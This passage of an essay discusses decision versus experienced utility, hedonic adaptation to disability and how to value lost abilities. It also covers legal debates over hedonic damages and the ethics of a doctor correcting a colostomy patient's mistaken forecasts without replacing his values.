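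The case for measuring feelings directly is that people's choices can be a bad guide to how they feel. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses, and the two have the same decision utility for him even though one causes him pain.

People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In an experiment Kahneman describes, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree but stayed unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, up to 80% chose the longer one. They seem to have judged each trial by its worst and last moments and ignored how long it lasted.

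Kahneman and colleagues report the same effect in a trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For half of them, the doctor left the tube in place for about a minute after finishing. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients less painful than what came before, and the patients who had it remembered the examination as less unpleasant than the others did. So even people who have been through two experiences may prefer the worse one, and an insider's choice doesn't prove which condition feels better.

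It is less clear what a doctor should do with this result. The extra minute adds discomfort, but it could still be good for patients if a milder memory made them more willing to return for their next examination.

Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health*, argue that decision utility is unlikely to give meaningful information about how different experiences feel, and that economists should develop more direct measures of experienced utility. Kahneman describes one candidate, the U-index, which is the share of a person's time in which her strongest feeling is negative. It averages about 18% among American women, but the tenth of people who suffer most account for close to 40% of the time spent suffering. Kahneman concludes that a policy to reduce suffering should probably start with mental illness and chronic pain. *Adaptation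 and illness severity* adds that if health services ignore how hard it is to adapt to depression, they may underestimate its severity and give people who have it too low a priority.

These are good reasons to measure experienced utility, but they don't show that nothing else matters. Kahneman and colleagues say that their theory applies only where a separate value judgment makes experienced utility a relevant standard. That judgment is easy to accept for a colonoscopy, which people value only for its medical results, but more controversial for twenty years of someone's life.

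Adding up moments also leaves out their order. A life that goes from misery to joy gets the same total as one that goes from joy to misery, though most people would rather have the first. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems with two of the theory's assumptions, separability and time neutrality. Separability means roughly that a moment's contribution doesn't depend on the moments around it, and time neutrality means roughly that it doesn't matter when the moment comes.

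Kahneman says in the lecture that he once took total experienced utility as the measure of well-being but found that position untenable. He came to favour a "hybrid model", in which people's feelings and what they think of their lives both matter. The two correlate at only about 0.4, or perhaps 0.6 after correction for measurement error, so neither can substitute for the other.

### Equal moods and lost abilities

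Loewenstein and Ubel object that a government guided only by experienced utility might treat a rise in paraplegia as neutral and stop paying to prevent spinal injuries. This overstates the problem a little, because the hill-walker's two bad years and any lasting effect on her mood would give even that government a reason to prevent her injury.

But suppose a harmless drug could make her adapt at once. With the drug, her total utility would be 16.0, the same as if she had never been paralysed. Anyone who counts only feelings must say giving her the drug is as good as preventing the injury. Most people would find that hard to accept, which suggests they care about walking for reasons other than how it feels.

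Loewenstein and Ubel give other examples of things people value apart from their moods. A wine expert may enjoy an ordinary glass less than a beginner does, but wouldn't want to lose the ability to tell wines apart. Sigmund Freud, in pain from illness, refused anything stronger than aspirin because he wanted to think clearly. In one study, parents reported being happier shopping for groceries than spending time with their children, but few people would conclude that the parents should have spent more time shopping.

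Loewenstein and Ubel also describe an experiment in which people read about a patient who lives to 70 and spends the last 30 days in intensive care, with problems that include pain and too little say over treatment. Asked how much healthy life they would give up to improve one of four aspects of care in that last month, people gave a median answer of more than seven months. That is more than feelings alone could easily justify, because on the dialysis study's scale, a month at the best possible mood instead of the worst is worth only five months at a mood of 0.8.

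The amounts may not mean much, though, because improving all four aspects was worth 8.3 months, hardly more than improving one. People who had just read about a terrible last month may also have given it too much weight, which would be another example of the focusing illusion.

Philosophers' theories of what makes a life go well give different readings of the hill-walker's case:

- On hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, she loses nothing once her mood has recovered.
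- On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. She is worse off if she still wants to walk in the hills and can't, however cheerful she is.
- On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If being able to move about freely is one of these, she is worse off even if she no longer cares about it.

A desire theory fits what Adler says about preferences for things outside one's own mind, and it could explain why contented patients would give up years of life to be well. But it has difficulty with desires that change over time. The hill-walker wants to walk now, but in ten years she may want only to finish her novel. If so, a desire theorist has to decide whether her old desire still counts. Loewenstein and Ubel mention addiction as a case where experienced utility does better. An addict may get exactly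 what he wants every day, and a measure of feelings can still show that addiction has made his life worse.

The capability approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed, is close to an objective list theory of well-being. On this approach, how well people are doing depends on what they are able to do and be, including things they never choose to do. A woman who never travels still loses something if she becomes unable to. Anyone applying the approach has to specify which abilities matter and how broadly to describe them. For example, a wheelchair and a lift at the station may restore someone's ability to get around town, but they won't restore the ability to climb a rocky path.

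Money raises the same problem. The families in Latin American slums who won a new house became less satisfied with it over time, but it still kept their floor dry. A hedonist who knew that the whole gain in happiness would disappear would have to value the house only for the happiness it brought before then and any benefit to the family's health. A desire theorist would ask whether the family still wanted a dry floor, and a capability theorist would ask what the house let them do. Anyone who thinks the house is still worth having after the pleasure fades should hesitate to conclude that a disability does no harm after the distress fades.

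Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither decision utility, which is inferred from people's choices, nor experienced utility, which is measured by their moods, is enough to guide policy. Choices reflect bad forecasts, and moods leave out things people reasonably care about. Where a policy affects individual choices, they would give people convincing information about how others actually feel and then let them choose by whatever standard they like. For decisions that individuals can't make for themselves, such as how much to spend on roads, they suggest having a random sample of citizens hear the research on experienced utility and then deliberate. For example, the citizens might learn that long commutes make people unhappy and still vote for a new suburb because they want gardens.

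This procedure would keep out some factual errors, but it wouldn't determine how much weight a garden deserves against an hour of daily irritation. Loewenstein and Ubel leave that judgment to the citizens. Kahneman likewise thinks that a state of health has no single utility value, and that policymakers have to make the hard choices themselves instead of expecting survey answers to settle them.

### Payments for lost enjoyment of life

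Courts have to set a dollar amount for disability even though philosophers disagree about how bad it is for a person. In many American states, someone injured through another's fault can receive "hedonic damages" for lost enjoyment of life, in addition to medical costs and usually separate from damages for pain. Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007), in *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, argue that courts should stop awarding hedonic damages for disability.

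Bagenstos and Schlanger start from research on adaptation. They say that most people who become disabled end up about as happy as before, while judges and jurors, who mostly aren't disabled, expect much worse. A trial also encourages focalism, because everyone spends days thinking about the injury. In one case, an escalator had cut off three of a six-year-old boy's toes. The jurors and judges disregarded extensive evidence that he had adapted. Bagenstos and Schlanger suspect they assumed he would be unhappy later, when he couldn't play football for his school.

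They also think the awards do harm. To get the money, a plaintiff has to say in court that she enjoys life less, and saying so repeatedly may lead her to believe it. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from research on people who keep dwelling on a trauma, and from a comparison with people who become convinced they can't work in the course of proving it to get disability benefits.

Bagenstos and Schlanger also worry that hedonic damages treat disability as a private tragedy and draw attention away from things society could change, such as stairs and employers. They discuss Eric Nemmers, who had cerebral palsy and an intellectual disability because of negligent care at his birth. The judge thought $400,000 could console him by paying for things like a big-screen television or a birthday party with a magician. Bagenstos and Schlanger would have had the court award money for help with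 reading, job training and independent living. They would still make defendants pay for pain, medical care, equipment, personal assistance and lost opportunities, and they think total damages might be higher than they are now.

Part of the factual case is too strong. In the German and British panels, severely disabled people remained less satisfied on average than they had been before their disability, and some individuals lose far more than the average. Bagenstos and Schlanger admit that they would refuse hedonic damages even to a plaintiff who had become less happy, and they defend this by arguing that the awards hurt disabled people as a group. Their conclusion therefore depends on this policy judgment as well as on the research on adaptation.

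Another reply is that damages should make up for lost abilities as well as lost happiness. A South Carolina court defined hedonic damages as covering limits on a person's ability "to participate in and derive pleasure from" normal activities. A man who can no longer swim, but enjoys the radio as much as he enjoyed swimming, has lost the activity without losing any pleasure overall. Sen argued similarly that a cheerful disabled person is still deprived in what he can do, and shouldn't lose help because he is cheerful.

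Bagenstos and Schlanger answer that calling disabled people "deprived" takes the non-disabled body as the standard. Wheelchair racers finish marathons well ahead of the fastest runners, and blind people who know braille can read in the dark. The barrier to work is often a building without a ramp, and a court can award money for that without calling the person's life a tragedy.

This works for many abilities but not all. Bagenstos and Schlanger give the example of a gifted amateur pianist who loses both hands. Accommodations such as ramps would not let her play again. Bagenstos and Schlanger would award no damages for her lost pleasure, but they suggest that damages for permanent impairment might compensate her for having fewer activities to choose from.

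That seems a better solution than hedonic damages or nothing. A jury wouldn't have to decide that she is miserable to recognise that she can no longer play, and she wouldn't lose money by becoming happier again. It wouldn't completely remove the worry about stigma, since her lawyer would still have to list what she can't do.

The jury would also have to decide how much to award. Before the accident, the pianist might have refused to give up her hands for any sum. Once she has adapted, a small sum might make her as happy as she was before. Bagenstos and Schlanger accept that either amount could count as the "actual harm", and that the choice between them is a matter of policy. A hedonist has reason to use the smaller amount, plus something for the distress before she adapted. A desire theorist would use the amount from before the accident, provided that it didn't rest on a mistaken forecast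 of lifelong misery. A capability theorist would start with the cost of restoring what she could do, and would have no obvious price for whatever nobody can restore.

### A patient who would rather die than have a colostomy

Good advice can sometimes rely only on the patient's own values. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an experiment in which people chose between two operations for colon cancer. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients.

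| | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cured without complications | 800 | 800 |
| Cured, with one of four complications | 0 | 40 |
| Dead from the cancer | 200 | 160 |

The complications were a colostomy, chronic diarrhoea, occasional abdominal pain and a wound infection lasting a year. More than 90% of people said they would prefer each of these to death. Anyone with that preference should choose the second operation, which replaces 40 deaths with 40 complications, yet most people chose the first. An adviser who points this out isn't telling people what to value, because they themselves ranked the complications above death. Even so, people resisted the researchers' attempts to change their minds.

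The rest said they would rather be dead than live with a colostomy or the wound infection. The first operation could be the right choice for them if they are right about what a colostomy would be like. Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that they are, given the moods colostomy patients report.

Suppose one of them, a retired bus driver, really does have bowel cancer. He refuses an operation that would probably save his life, because it would leave him with a permanent colostomy. He says he would be wretched every day and would never swim again. He also says he couldn't respect himself if he had lost control of his body, however he felt.

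The first two reasons are predictions, and his doctor can correct them. She can show him how people with colostomies rate their moods, introduce him to some of them, and tell him whether he could still swim. His third reason isn't a forecast of how he will feel, so evidence about moods doesn't count against it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose he judges life after the operation by his mood and his control over his body, each on a scale from −10 to 10, and a weighted total below zero means he would rather die. He now gives mood a weight of 0.4 and control 0.6. After two years with a colostomy, he would weight them 0.8 and 0.2.

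| | Mood | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own forecast, his present values | −8 | −5 | −6.2 |
| An accurate forecast, his present values | 6 | −5 | −0.6 |
| An accurate forecast, his later values | 6 | −5 | 3.8 |

The accurate forecast removes most of his objection, but he would still refuse. The operation comes out as the better choice only if the doctor also replaces his present values with the ones he would acquire. If she says that the research on forecasting proves him wrong, she has replaced his values while claiming only to correct his forecast. With slightly different numbers, the accurate forecast alone would have changed his mind, so she has good reason to offer it and see whether it does.

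In practice the two are harder to separate, because some forms of adaptation are changes in values. As *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out, people adapt by learning new skills, but they may also change their view of what matters in life or expect less of themselves. The doctor can present new skills simply as things the patient will be able to do, but the patient may not welcome the other changes. *Beyond prognosis*, on severe brain injury, points out that a prognosis can describe how well a patient will function but not what that will come to mean to him.

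The doctor should still tell him about such changes. Many people stop minding the loss of control, which bears on his own future, and he may find this comforting or alarming. She respects his values if she lets him decide what to make of it and doesn't treat the approval he would give in two years as consent today.

What she may do beyond correcting his forecast depends partly on what makes a life good for him:

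| View | May she correct his forecast? | May she judge his good by the values he would acquire? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | She should go by his later feelings, even if his present values conflict with them |
| Desire theory that counts present desires | Yes | No |
| Desire theory that counts desires over a whole life | Yes | Partly, since later desires count alongside present ones |
| Objective-list or capability theory | Yes | Neither set of values decides; she should ask what his life would contain or allow him to do |

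The theory doesn't solve a problem with the third row. The bus driver will have the later desires only if he has the operation, so counting them in its favour means using an effect of the operation to help justify it. Ignoring them isn't obviously right either, because they will be his own desires if he lives.

None of these views by itself gives the doctor permission to operate against the patient's will. A hedonist may be sure the operation would be good for the patient and still think that patients have a right to refuse, or that overriding refusals would frighten people away from the hospital. An objective-list theorist may count running one's own life among the things that are good for people. So a doctor who holds either view can keep arguing with the patient, but the decision remains the patient's.

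The bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes calls correcting a patient's forecast paternalistic but justified, because the patient's judgment "is likely to be distorted". Her views appear in *Affective forecasting may impact medical ethics*, an article about her 2008 paper with J. Strain. She wants doctors to feel free to question what patients expect. Questioning the bus driver's prediction of misery is mild paternalism, if it is paternalism at all. But he may not share a bias that most people have, and he may know that he took years to recover from smaller setbacks.

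Rhodes and Strain also warn that doctors make the same errors. A doctor who dreads colostomies could accept the bus driver's refusal too quickly, believing this was kind. Gornick and Zikmund-Fisher (2019) recommend using research on decisions to detect and correct forecasting errors in ethics consultations, while acknowledging that patients' experiences and values differ.

Even an honest correction can influence more than the forecast. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, the order in which people read about a treatment's risks and benefits affects their choices, and stories from other patients can lead them to ignore more informative statistics. They think a decision aid should inform patients thoroughly about how outcomes would affect their moods, but shouldn't compel them to choose on that basis. The same limit would apply to a value learner that advised the bus driver. If its developers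 had trained it to maximise patients' satisfaction a year later, it would already be judging by his later feelings or values, whether or not anyone had decided it should.

Deciding for patients who can't speak for themselves is harder, because nobody can give them an accurate forecast and see whether they change their minds. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* describes an argument by Graham that following such patients' past wishes may not be in their present interests, since those wishes probably rested on mistaken ideas about disability. That is a reason to look for the values behind a past refusal of treatment. Evidence that a woman isn't miserable undermines her refusal of life support if she wrote it only because she expected constant misery, but not if she wrote it because she didn't want to live without recognising her children.

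According to the same review, families often continue treatment while saying that the patient would not have wanted to live like this, though one study found the reverse. Relatives who continue treatment may be correcting a forecast they now think was wrong, or substituting their own hopes for the patient's values. To counter patients' distorted forecasts, Rhodes would emphasize appointing someone to decide for them over writing detailed instructions. That person can consider facts the patient didn't foresee, but needs to know why the patient feared the condition as well as which treatments they refused.
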